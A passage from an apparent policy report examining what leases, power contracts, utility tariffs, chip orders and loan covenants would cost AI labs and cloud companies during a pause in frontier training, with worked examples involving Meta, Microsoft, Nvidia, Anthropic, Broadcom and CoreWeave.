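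If the campus has lost most of its value, Meta would have to pay $18 billion at once to leave. Renewing for another four years at the same rent would cost about $12.3 billion, spread over those years, and the guarantee's threshold would be lower by the end. Meta might well therefore keep renting a campus it hardly needed. The guarantee can make a four-year lease work more like a much longer one, especially when demand for data centers is weak.

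A halt by Meta alone might trigger little or no payment, since the campus would probably hold its value. If every lab halted for several years, the campus could lose much of its value when Meta had the least use for it.

Very little of this appears as debt. Meta would include the rent for later years in its lease liability only if renewal were "reasonably certain", which Moody's takes to mean a chance above 70 percent. It would record a payment under the guarantee only if the payment were "probable". When renewal is likely but not reasonably certain, Meta can leave out both, and at the end of 2025 it had recorded no liability for the guarantee. Moody's sensibly objects that Meta will either stay and pay rent or leave and perhaps owe a large sum, so the agency may add its own estimate to Meta's debt. Anyone estimating the cost of a halt from balance sheets would need to make a similar adjustment.

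Meta may also carry some of the risk that construction runs late. The blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, summarizes terms reported by the rating agency S&P under which Meta must pay full rent from June 1, 2029, even if the campus isn't ready. Meta gets credits back gradually, and it also covers costs above 105 percent of the budget. If this summary is right, Meta would have to pay rent on Hyperion during a delay past June 1, 2029, unlike a lab with a typical compute contract, which is spared payment when delivery is late.

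Alphabet, by contrast, guarantees other companies' rent. At the end of September 2026 it had promised to cover $48 billion of data center rent, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). If one of those tenants defaults, Alphabet pays and gets the space, whereas Meta would be paying to leave a data center. During a halt, guarantees like Alphabet's would protect landlords whose tenants are small cloud companies by moving the loss to a company that can afford it.

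### What Microsoft could walk away from

In February 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft was pulling out of data center deals at several stages (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025, *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*). The table lists their findings. The analysts gave no costs, so those in the last column are inferred from the kind of commitment.

| Stage | What Microsoft reportedly did | Probable cost of leaving |
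|---|---|---|
| Deals of about 100 megawatts each | Walked away from several | Low |
| Statements of qualifications, which usually lead to a lease | Stopped turning them into leases | Low |
| Agreements on larger sites | Let more than a gigawatt expire | Low, beyond any fees already paid |
| Signed leases | Voided "a couple of hundred megawatts" | Depends on the lease |

Microsoft gave up perhaps five times as much capacity by letting agreements on larger sites expire as it did by voiding signed leases. This is consistent with leaving becoming much more expensive once a company signs. A tenant may still be able to leave a signed lease before it begins. Kohli and colleagues note that construction delays can give the tenant a right to terminate, even when the delay has an outside cause. If the building is on time, the tenant may have to negotiate a termination payment instead.

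The report is limited evidence. TD Cowen relied on inquiries among suppliers, and Microsoft declined to comment on it, though the company repeated its plan to spend more than $80 billion on infrastructure that fiscal year. The analysts also changed their emphasis within days. They first thought Microsoft might have too much capacity, then wrote that OpenAI was moving its business to other suppliers such as Oracle and that the overall effect on demand for data centers was neutral.

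Microsoft's retreat from leasing didn't last either. Its commitments under leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to 9fin's *Off balance sheet on the mind*.

### Leases in a year-long halt

Suppose a lab rents the example campus's buildings directly, for $2 billion a year, and halts training for a year. If the lease has begun, the lab owes the full $2 billion, plus taxes, insurance and upkeep if the lease is triple-net. It can use the buildings for inference, or perhaps sublet them if the landlord agrees. The year of the halt still counts as one of the lease's fifteen years.

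If the site is still under construction, the lab usually owes no rent yet. If the landlord hands over the buildings six months into the halt, the lab owes $1 billion for the rest of that year, and the buildings may sit empty if the lab has put off ordering chips. If the landlord is late enough, the lab may be able to terminate the lease and save the whole $30 billion, but the lab's own decision to halt would not normally give it that right. Under terms like those reported for Hyperion, the rent would start on the agreed date even if the buildings were not ready.

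A lab that lets a lease option lapse loses only what it paid for the option. A reader of datacenterrichness describes a 300-megawatt lease whose options would raise its value from $7.5 billion to $18.5 billion, so a tenant that let them all lapse would avoid $11 billion of future payments. With vacancy near 1 percent, a lab that halted alone would probably lose the site to a competitor, but if every lab halted, it might get the same site back for less.

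## Power purchase agreements and minimum electricity charges

When a data center's chips stop running, electricity is the only large operating cost that falls, and how much it falls depends on how the site buys its power.

Many companies sign power purchase agreements, long-term contracts to buy a generator's electricity at agreed prices. Under a physical agreement, the generator delivers power to the buyer, usually over the public grid. Under a financial agreement, the generator sells its power on the open market, and one side pays the other the difference between the market price and the agreed price. The buyer gets its electricity elsewhere.

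A data center on the grid also needs a utility to connect it. A large-load tariff sets out the utility's prices and conditions for very large customers. It always covers delivery over the utility's wires, and in some states it also covers the power itself. Some data centers avoid part of this by having another company build and run gas generators on site.

| Contract | What the buyer owes when it uses less | Can it resell unused power? |
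|---|---|---|
| Physical power purchase agreement | The agreed price for what the plant delivers | Usually, at the market price |
| Financial power purchase agreement | The same price gap as before | It has none to resell |
| Large-load tariff | Less for energy, but at least a minimum for reserved capacity | No, though another customer may take over some capacity |
| On-site gas contract | A fixed fee for the generators, plus less fuel | Only if the site can send power to the grid |

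### Power bought years ahead

Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $70 per megawatt-hour for 7 million megawatt-hours a year, roughly what a 900-megawatt nuclear plant generates. A halt then cuts its consumption by 80 percent. Under a physical agreement, it resells 5.6 million megawatt-hours. Under a financial one, it pays the gap on all 7 million:

yearly payment = (agreed price − market price) × plant's output

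| Market price | Physical: loss on the resold power | Financial: yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | None (gains $56 million) | None (receives $70 million) |
| $50 | $112 million | $140 million |
| $35 | $196 million | $245 million |

The halt causes little of this loss. The buyer was already paying $20 above the $50 market price for every megawatt-hour, whether it used the power or resold it. The financial payment does not depend on the buyer's consumption.

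A halt adds to the loss only if it lowers the market price. One idle campus would barely affect prices across a large grid. If every lab halted, prices could fall in regions where data centers use much of the power. A drop from $50 to $35 would cost this buyer another $105 million a year under the financial agreement.

Reselling is also easier for some companies than others. Google has had federal permission to trade wholesale power since 2010. A lab without a trading business would probably have to sell through a supplier and accept a lower price.

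The best-known agreement of this kind involves a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In September 2024, Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, announced that it would restart Unit 1, which closed in 2019 for economic reasons, and sell power from it to Microsoft for 20 years (Constellation, 2024). The reactor, renamed the Crane Clean Energy Center, will add about 835 megawatts to the grid.

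According to Orrick's *Microsoft Signs 20-Year PPA with Constellation* (2024), Microsoft is buying this power to help match the electricity its data centers use in PJM, a 13-state grid region, with carbon-free energy. The plant will supply the grid as a whole, so its power would still have buyers if Microsoft switched off a data center.

The price and the terms on which Microsoft could leave are confidential. If the plant runs about 90 percent of the time, it will generate 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year. Every $10 per megawatt-hour by which the agreed price exceeds the market price would cost Microsoft about $66 million a year, with or without a halt.

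A short halt now might not affect this agreement, because buyers normally start paying under such agreements when the plant starts delivering, and this plant has yet to restart. In June 2026 federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from another plant to this one, and the restart was due in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its environmental review in September and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

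If only Microsoft wanted less power, it could probably find another buyer for the excess. In October 2026, Google signed its own 20-year agreement with Constellation for 890 megawatts of extra capacity at 11 existing reactors in the same region, according to *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates* (Patel, 2026).

Contracts for on-site gas generators are harder to leave. The owner has usually installed the generators for one customer, so it charges a fixed fee for keeping them available and passes on the cost of fuel. In March 2025 the pipeline company Williams announced a project of this kind costing about $1.6 billion, under a ten-year agreement at mostly fixed prices. A customer that halts training saves on fuel but still pays the fee, and it may also have to pay for space it reserved on a gas pipeline.

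If an on-site plant for the example campus cost $3 billion and the owner recovered that over ten years, the fee would be $0.3 billion a year before interest and profit. The campus could sell its unused power only through a grid connection built to send power out. Many sites use on-site gas because they could not get a large enough connection.

### How a minimum demand charge works

A utility bill for a large customer usually has two main parts. The energy charge covers the electricity used over the month. The demand charge depends on the highest rate at which the customer drew power, because the utility has to build lines and substations big enough for that peak. A minimum demand charge puts a floor under the second part:

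billed demand = the larger of (actual peak demand) and (minimum share × reserved capacity)

The example campus has reserved 1,000 megawatts and pays $0.6 billion a year for electricity. Suppose energy charges and demand charges each make up half of that bill, and a halt cuts both consumption and peak demand to 20 percent of normal. With a minimum share of 85 percent, the utility bills the campus for 850 megawatts of demand, although it never draws more than 200.

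| | Normal year | 20% load, no minimum | 20% load, 85% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy charge | $300 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Demand charge | $300 million | $60 million | $255 million |
| Total | $600 million | $120 million | $315 million |

With the minimum charge, the bill falls by $285 million to about $0.32 billion. That saving is about 2 percent of the lab's $12 billion compute payment. Without the minimum, the campus would save another $195 million.

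The cloud company pays the utility, so it keeps the saving unless its contract with the lab passes electricity costs through. A training halt is unlikely to cut the load to 20 percent while the site is still serving users. At half load, the bill would be $405 million, including the same $255 million demand charge, which stops falling once the peak drops below 850 megawatts.

### AEP Ohio's data center tariff

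AEP Ohio (2026), the utility that serves the data center cluster around Columbus, last revised its data center tariff on August 28. The tariff applies to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts. For sites that signed up after it took effect in July 2025, the minimum share rises from 60 percent for the smallest to 85 percent for those above about 117 megawatts. Sites that signed up earlier have a 60 percent minimum.

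AEP Ohio measures a customer's actual peak as its highest half-hour of demand each month. A campus that ran every chip for half an hour would be billed for its full 1,000 megawatts that month, even if it was nearly idle the rest of the time.

A new customer commits to eight years plus a "load ramp" of up to four years, during which its reserved capacity increases. Throughout this term it owes the minimum charges even if it reduces, suspends or ends its service. It can end this obligation early only after five years at full capacity, by paying 36 months of minimum charges. At that point the contract has three years left, so the fee equals what the customer would have owed by staying.

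The sums are smaller than in the example because this tariff covers only delivery, and data centers mostly buy their power from separate suppliers. A campus connected directly to the high-voltage network pays a transmission charge of $6.74 per kilowatt per month. For 850 megawatts, that is about $69 million a year, or 0.6 percent of the lab's compute payment. The charge at full load would be about $81 million, so a halt would save about $12 million a year. Any saving on the power itself depends on the campus's contract with its supplier.

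If a data center drops or loses its supplier during a halt, an August 2026 order requires it to give 180 days' notice and pay the full cost of the power bought for it, according to The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026). It cannot simply switch to the power AEP Ohio buys for households.

A customer can lower its minimum charge by transferring up to 25 percent of its capacity to another data center, but it may not profit from the transfer, according to AEP Ohio's customer summary, *Data Center Tariff*. The example campus would save about $17 million a year by transferring 250 megawatts. If only one lab halted, it should easily find a taker, since developers had proposed another 30,000 megawatts of projects in the area, according to News From The States. If every lab halted, many of those developers might no longer want the power.

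A halt during construction could cost more than one after the site opens. If a customer cancels, or delays the project by more than 12 months before the planned connection date, it must repay everything AEP Ohio spent on building the connection. If AEP Ohio finishes its work but the customer never connects, the customer must pay charges based on its reserved capacity for the whole initial term. A six-week halt would trigger neither rule, but a two-year halt could easily trigger the first.

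### Dominion's tariff in Virginia

Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. From January 1, 2027, its main utility, Dominion, will have stricter terms than AEP Ohio for customers that reserve or draw at least 25 megawatts and use power steadily. The state's utility regulator, the Virginia State Corporation Commission (2025), approved the terms.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion |
|---|---|---|
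| Minimum share | 85% for large sites, wires only | 85% for wires, 60% for generation |
| Contract length | 8 years plus a ramp of up to 4 | 14 years, including a ramp of up to 4 |
| Exit fee | 3 years of minimum charges, once 5 years have passed at full capacity | All remaining minimum charges |
| Giving up capacity | Up to 25%, if another data center takes it | 20% free, and 30% more if another customer takes it |
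| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges, unless the customer's finances are strong | $1.5 million per megawatt, cut by up to 70% for good credit |

The contract length and collateral requirements apply only to customers that sign from 2027 on. Many existing sites will still have to pay the minimum charges, though those that Dominion served before 2016 are exempt.

The customer's right to give up 20 percent of reserved capacity for free would help little in a halt, because it requires 36 months' notice. If a lab gave notice on the first day of a two-year halt, the reduction would take effect a year after the halt ended. The regulator allowed exemptions from the minimum for planned maintenance, but a campus that has stopped training by choice would have difficulty qualifying.

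The 60 percent minimum on generation applies even to most new customers that buy power from another supplier. Dominion argued that it must plan and build power plants years ahead for large customers that may later come back to it, and the regulator agreed. A halted campus in Virginia could therefore owe Dominion a minimum for generation while also paying another supplier for power it isn't using.

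Collateral could discourage customers from signing a contract more than the minimum charges would discourage them from halting. In Virginia, a 1-gigawatt customer with weak credit would have to provide $1.5 billion in the form of cash, a bank's letter of credit or another company's guarantee. In Ohio, the minimum transmission charges for the example campus would total about $0.75 billion over twelve years, so the collateral would be about $0.37 billion. Both utilities release the collateral gradually as the customer pays its bills.

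### Who pays for the lines and plants

A utility recovers the cost of its network from all its customers. If a data center leaves, the utility still has to pay for the lines it built, and other customers' bills go up. The sums are large because data centers use so much power compared with everything else on the network. AEP Ohio had agreed to connect another 4,000 megawatts of data centers by 2030, as much as all of central Ohio contributed to peak demand in 2023, according to testimony reported by News From The States.

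Regulators set minimum charges to protect households and other businesses from this risk. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO 2025) adopted AEP Ohio's tariff partly to stop the cost of underused lines from shifting to other customers. In its order, the commission described "systematic, data center industry-wide risks" that other kinds of customers do not bring (quoted by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry). A halt at every lab would fit that description, because many sites would cut their power use at once.

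Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed these terms and backed an alternative. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), the alternative would have shifted more costs onto residential bills. The Counsel was not a neutral party, since it represents residential customers and had signed the winning settlement. But weaker minimums would predictably shift some risk back to other customers.

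In July 2026, Virginia's regulator changed how Dominion divides transmission costs among customers, taking into account the 85 percent minimum for transmission and forecast growth in data centers. For a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, the projected increase in the transmission charge fell from $2.90 to $0.94, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*. The minimum accounts for only part of that reduction, because the method of dividing costs also changed.

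Minimum charges still leave other customers with some risk, because lines and power plants last much longer than the contracts. Suppose a utility spends $400 million on a line for one campus and recovers the cost evenly over 40 years. When a 12-year contract ends, it still has $280 million to recover. If no one takes over the capacity, other customers will probably have to pay. With a 60 percent minimum on generation, the utility also has to recover the other 40 percent by selling power elsewhere or charging other customers. A broad halt might lower wholesale power prices, which would offset some of the cost to households.

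Exit fees reduce other customers' bills only if the regulator makes the utility pass them on. POWER Magazine reports that the Ohio settlement requires AEP Ohio to record exit fees and any collateral it collects as a liability, with interest, so that it does not recover the same costs twice. Virginia's regulator has left the treatment of exit fees to later cases.

Constellation has no such customers to fall back on at Three Mile Island. It sells power in a competitive market, so if Microsoft stopped paying and the market price were too low, Constellation's shareholders would take the loss first. Taxpayers also have a stake, because the US Department of Energy is lending $1 billion for the restart (Constellation, 2025). The loan matures in October 2055, according to New Project Media's *Constellation skips call; touts nuclear and Calpine data center deals*. If Microsoft's 20-year contract starts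 in 2027, it will end about eight years before the loan matures.

### Electricity as an obstacle to a halt

The example campus suggests that electricity contracts are a minor obstacle to a halt, although they are sometimes cited as a major one because they are long and charge for unused capacity. The campus's whole electricity bill is 5 percent of the lab's compute payment, so even the harshest contract could not make much difference.

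| Terms, with the load at 20% | Yearly bill | Saving as a share of the $12 billion compute payment |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | $0.12 billion | 4.0% |
| 60% minimum | $0.24 billion | 3.0% |
| 85% for wires, 60% for generation | $0.28 billion | 2.7% |
| 85% minimum | $0.32 billion | 2.4% |
| Full payment regardless of use | $0.60 billion | None |

(The third row assumes that wires and generation each make up half of the demand charge.)

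The harshest power contract terms cost $0.48 billion a year more than the most lenient. Over a six-week halt, the difference is about $55 million, compared with $1.4 billion in compute payments. A lab that could afford to leave its chips idle would be unlikely to decide against a halt because of the electricity charges.

The contracts matter more to a cloud company that has lost its customer. Suppose Dominion's terms applied to the example campus and the lab left when its five-year compute contract ended. If the cloud company then closed the site, it would immediately owe nine more years of minimum charges, about $2 billion under the split assumed in the table. It would still owe the landlord ten times as much in rent.

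## Chip orders and chip leases

Chips are the largest expense on the example campus. The cloud company pays $6.3 billion a year on its chip loan, more than twice what it pays for rent and electricity combined. Commitments for those chips begin well before the loan, when the chip designer reserves factory capacity years ahead. A cloud company then orders finished racks, which are cabinets of connected chips. In some deals, a separate company buys the racks and leases them to the lab.

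### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the silicon wafers. Other companies supply memory, package and test the chips, and assemble the racks. Many of these suppliers need a year or more to add capacity, and they want a commitment from Nvidia before they build.

Nvidia's commitments rose from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in the three months to January 2026, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. They reached $390 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). Shilov also gives a total of $540 billion, which includes commitments to customers. Part of the extra $150 billion may be for computing capacity that Nvidia rents from cloud companies for its own research, for which it had committed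 $27.0 billion by January.

These are large sums even for Nvidia. *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Third Quarter Fiscal 2027* (2026) reports revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 percent, so the goods Nvidia sold that quarter cost it about $29 billion. At that pace, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of production. It would cover less time if sales grow by about 75 percent next fiscal year, as Nvidia expects. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that the supply agreements extend through the end of the decade.

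The agreements cover most steps of production. *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners* (2026) lists wafers, packaging, contract manufacturing and substrates, the thin boards that connect a chip to the rest of the system. Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that Nvidia is also paying to expand chip testing and the supply of optical parts. The commitments probably also include memory, which chip designers have to reserve well in advance.

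Much of the new capacity will arrive in 2027 and 2028. Kinsus, a substrate maker, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028. A one-year halt that began now would end before then. If Nvidia cancelled the expansion because of the halt, it might not have enough substrates when training resumed.

Nvidia has told investors in its annual reports that it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before it places firm orders, though it may owe the supplier's costs up to that point. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the $390 billion Nvidia can still change.

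Nvidia suddenly lost a market in April 2025, when the US government told the company that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip designed for that market. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase obligations. It had first expected up to $5.5 billion, but it reused some of the materials. The government granted some licenses in August. A training halt should cost Nvidia less per chip, because the H20 was deliberately weakened and had few buyers outside China, while today's chips would still be useful for inference.

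### What a cloud company can cancel

Nvidia has to commit to its suppliers before it has commitments from many of its customers. In past annual reports, it warned investors that customers could generally cancel, change or delay purchase orders with little notice and no penalty. If that were still true of every order, a halt would move much of the cost of unwanted chips from the cloud companies to Nvidia.

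A large order placed during a shortage may be much firmer. The seller can ask for a deposit, or refuse to reserve racks for a customer that wants the right to cancel. A cloud company with a firm order must accept and pay for the racks, even if its lab has stopped training. For the example campus, the racks would cost about $35 billion at the price Huang gave in 2025.

The cloud company may not want to cancel anyway, because without chips it has nothing to bill its lab for. It would want to cancel mainly if it doubted the lab would pay.

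### Broadcom's lease and the notes that pay the rent

Anthropic also uses TPUs, chips that Google develops with the chip company Broadcom. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Anthropic can cover these fees by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later. The agreement took effect on March 31, 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

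Broadcom never pays out cash under the notes. They can only take the place of rent, so Anthropic could not use them for salaries or for its minimum payments to Google and Amazon.

A note issued in normal conditions carries 9 percent interest a year. One issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period" carries 13 percent. Anthropic doesn't pay the interest in cash as it builds up. Each quarter's interest goes onto the debt and then earns interest itself:

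debt = rent × (1 + annual rate / 4)^(number of quarters)

| $1 billion of rent paid with notes | At 9% | At 13% |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | $1.093 billion | $1.136 billion |
| After two years | $1.195 billion | $1.292 billion |
| After three years | $1.306 billion | $1.468 billion |

The table assumes quarterly compounding and no early repayment. Over three years, the higher rate adds about $160 million to the cost of postponing each $1 billion.

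Suppose the rent is $1 billion a quarter and Anthropic pays it with notes throughout a year-long halt, issuing one at the end of each quarter. Paying in cash would have cost $4 billion. At 9 percent interest, Anthropic owes $4.14 billion on the notes when the halt ends and $4.94 billion two years later. At 13 percent, it owes $4.20 billion and then $5.42 billion.

The notes would help Anthropic through a halt that left it short of cash, but it would owe more later. They would help less if Anthropic had already used much of the $42 billion, since it can also issue notes when nothing is wrong. The 13 percent rate suggests that Broadcom has to keep accepting notes during at least some breaches. A halt would not clearly be a breach if Anthropic kept its other promises.

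### The company that buys Google's chips for Anthropic

In mid-2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company created to own an asset and borrow against it. The vehicle would buy racks of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. As of June 3, no one had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026).

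The deal closed at slightly less than the reported size. By August 12, investors had committed $34.5 billion to the vehicle, AI XPV Platform, and the first racks were being deployed, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and the vehicle uses the lease payments to cover the interest and repay the debt. Broadcom, which is not a lender, supports most of the debt.

| Notes | Planned in June | Final | Interest | Broadcom's support |
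|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $25 billion | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Anthropic's payments will come to roughly $8 billion a year once all the racks are in place, if the interest averages about 6 percent and the payments repay all the debt within five years. Anthropic owes the payments whether it uses the racks for training, for inference or not at all.

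Broadcom's support made the debt cheaper, though perhaps by less than the arrangers had hoped. During negotiations, Semafor reported rates of 4.75 to 5 percent with the support and 8.75 to 9 percent without it, a gap of about 4 points. The gap between the final A2 and B rates is 2.75 points. Epoch AI points out that even the smaller gap overstates the support's value, because the vehicle also has to repay A2 investors before B investors. The B rate is close to the 9 percent on Broadcom's own notes, so 9 percent looks like an ordinary rate for lending to Anthropic without a guarantor.

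If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. After a sale, Broadcom covers what the A1 and A2 investors are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If the vehicle owes the full $34.5 billion and the racks sell for $15 billion, the A1 and A2 investors get the sale proceeds and another $15 billion from Broadcom, while the B investors get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion with the same debt outstanding, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B investors would recover $2 billion.

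The vehicle is separate from Broadcom's own lease to Anthropic, under which Broadcom supplies the equipment and waits for its money when Anthropic pays with notes. Outside investors fund the vehicle, and Broadcom pays only after a default. It is unclear whether the two arrangements cover any of the same racks. The vehicle may have bought equipment that Broadcom would otherwise have leased directly to Anthropic, so adding $42 billion to $34.5 billion could count some chips twice.

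Broadcom could eventually have as much as $71 billion at stake, before interest, if the $42 billion in notes and the $29 billion in support for the vehicle do not overlap. It therefore has a strong interest in Anthropic's ability to pay during a halt.

### Deliveries during a halt of a few months

Suppliers begin making racks long before they deliver them, so racks would keep arriving after a lab stopped training. Investors in AI XPV Platform expect to release their money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. If the stages are equal, each pays for about $2.2 billion of equipment. In a three-month halt, three or four stages would fall due, bringing Anthropic roughly $6 billion to $9 billion of new racks while it had no frontier model to train. (This assumes that the vehicle still meets its lenders' conditions.)

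A lab might want the deliveries to continue during a halt. On the example campus, the four blocks open three months apart. Suppose the lab halts training for three months, starting a month before the second block opens. The racks for that block are probably already finished. The third block opens a month after the halt ends, so the cloud company has to install many of that block's racks during the halt. If the company delays them, the lab will be short of capacity when training resumes.

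Delay would also be expensive for the cloud company. It borrows $6.25 billion for each block's chips, so deferring one block by three months would save it about $125 million in interest. But the company would lose $750 million in payments from the lab, or at best receive them later. A lab that wanted to defer a block would probably have to compensate the cloud company.

What companies can do with an order depends mainly on how far production has gone.

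| When the halt begins | Can they defer it? | Can someone else use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia has reserved factory capacity | Often, perhaps for a fee | Yes, Nvidia can make chips for other customers |
| The racks are in production | If the seller agrees | Usually, if they suit another customer's building |
| The racks are finished | Only by storing them | Yes, if the contract and export rules allow a resale |
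| The racks are running | No | Yes, the lab or cloud company can use them for inference or rent them out |

Storing finished racks for long makes little sense because Nvidia releases new chips about every year. For racks already in production, the best option is usually to find another buyer, so that the seller keeps its sale and the cloud company doesn't have to pay for them.

There are currently plenty of other customers. Nvidia could meet only about 70 percent of demand in August 2026, according to *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026). If one lab halted training, its cloud company could probably pass unwanted racks to them within weeks.

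The chip shortage would partly protect Nvidia's sales even if every lab halted training. Suppose customers want 100 racks and Nvidia can supply 70. If frontier training accounts for a quarter of demand, a halt cuts demand to 75 and Nvidia still sells everything. If it accounts for half, demand falls to 50 and 20 of the 70 racks have no buyer at current prices. Outsiders do not know training's real share of demand. The shortage may also be smaller than it looks, since customers who expect to receive less than they order have a reason to order more than they need.

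TPUs are harder to pass on to another company, because fewer companies have software that runs on them. Google is the obvious candidate to take them if Anthropic halts alone. Other labs might want them too, unless they have also halted. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe AI XPV Platform as the first step toward financing more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs, including OpenAI, through 2028.

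Orders for later years are easier to change, but changing them does little to help a lab during a short halt. According to Zinner, Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs due between 2028 and 2031, and that spending depends partly on whether certain deployment conditions are met. A halt of a few months in 2027 would be over before any of those TPUs arrived, so cutting the order would save no money during the halt and would leave Anthropic with fewer chips afterward.

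## Loan covenants, defaults and conditional funding

On the example campus, the cloud company borrowed $25 billion to buy chips that may be worth little by the time it has repaid the loan. The lender agreed because a lab had promised to pay $12 billion a year to use them. The chips' resale value matters to the lender mainly if the lab stops paying, because the lender may then have to seize the used chips and sell them.

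Lenders would rather act before that happens, so they write covenants into the loan, which are conditions the borrower must keep to avoid default. An important one for chip loans is a minimum debt service coverage ratio, which compares the borrower's income with the loan payments it owes:

ratio = (customer payments − running costs) / loan payments due

The example campus costs $3 billion a year to run, including rent and electricity, so its ratio is (12 − 3) / 6.3, or about 1.4. The ratio falls to 1 if the lab's payments drop by $2.7 billion, or about 22 percent. Below 1, the cloud company has to find money elsewhere to pay the lender. Lenders usually set the minimum above 1, so a much smaller drop can breach the covenant.

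| Required ratio | Least the lab can pay per year | Drop from $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | $11.5 billion | 4% |
| 1.15 | $10.2 billion | 15% |
| 1.00 | $9.3 billion | 22% |

A training halt does not breach this covenant as long as the lab keeps paying the full $12 billion. The ratio would rise slightly if the chips sat idle, because the electricity bill would fall.

Under the more flexible kind of contract, the lab must pay at least $10 billion a year. In a year-long halt, it could cut its payments to that minimum without breaching the contract, and the ratio would fall to 1.1. A careful lender would prevent this by lending against the minimum alone. With a required ratio of 1.35, the $10 billion minimum supports a loan of about $20.7 billion, compared with $26.6 billion for a fixed payment of $12 billion a year.

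Even the smaller loan could be at risk if the lab paid its true-up only at the end of the year. Until then, the lab would pay $1.5 billion a quarter for the capacity it used, and the ratio would be below 0.6. Lenders therefore need to consider when the lab pays as well as how much.

### The terms of one CoreWeave loan

CoreWeave borrows through subsidiaries, each of which holds particular customer contracts and the chips that serve them. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), signed in May, sets out the terms of one loan of up to $3.1 billion. The loan pays for equipment dedicated to two customer contracts, according to CoreWeave (2026). CoreWeave blacked out the customers' names and some other details in the public version of the agreement.

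The lenders have first claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns, including its chips, bank accounts and customer contracts. CoreWeave also guarantees the loan. The lenders financed up to about 71 percent of the equipment's cost, the same share as a $25 billion loan against $35 billion of chips on the example campus. CoreWeave had to fund the rest, so the equipment can lose some of its value before it is worth less than the loan.

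CoreWeave could draw the money in stages until September 30, 2026, if it met certain conditions each time. In general, the equipment had to have arrived, the halls had to have power, and the subsidiary could not be in default. The lenders could also refuse to lend more if either customer's contract had been breached badly enough to allow termination.

Conditions like these could hurt a cloud company in the middle of construction. If the lab on the example campus stopped paying after two of the four blocks had opened, the lender could withhold the $12.5 billion for the other two, while the cloud company might still be committed to buying the racks.

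Now that the drawing period has ended, the subsidiary must keep its ratio at 1.35 or higher. It calculates the ratio every month from the cash received and paid out over the previous three months, so an unpaid bill lowers the ratio even if the customer is certain to pay later. The subsidiary must also hold a reserve equal to three months' interest and one month's principal. For the example campus, that would be about $0.9 billion at the start, or less than two months of loan payments.

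CoreWeave took out two other large loans of this kind in 2026, and the terms differ a good deal. The margin in the table is the interest charged on top of SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing in dollars.

| Loan | Margin | Required ratio | Customer contracts behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | 1.15 | Meta |
| May, $3.1 billion | 4.5 points | 1.35 | Two customers, names withheld |
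| August, $2.6 billion | 5.5 points | 1.35 | Contracts shorter than the loan |

The March loan is backed by contracts with Meta worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). Meta could pay for idle chips out of its advertising revenue, so a halt would hardly threaten this loan. That helps explain why the lenders accepted a required ratio of only 1.15.

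The August loan carries more risk. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that its margin was a point above the May loan's. CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type had customer contracts that lasted until the debt matured. The August loan runs for about five years, but its customer contracts are shorter on average, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026). Its lenders are therefore counting on renewals or new customers. If a long halt began as the contracts expired, CoreWeave could have trouble repaying the loan even though no customer had missed a payment.

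### What happens when a customer stops paying

Suppose the example campus had a loan on the May terms, everyone paid monthly, and the lab missed one payment of $1 billion. Over three months the cloud company would collect $2 billion instead of $3 billion. After running costs it would have $1.25 billion to cover loan payments of about $1.6 billion, a ratio of 0.8, when the loan requires 1.35.

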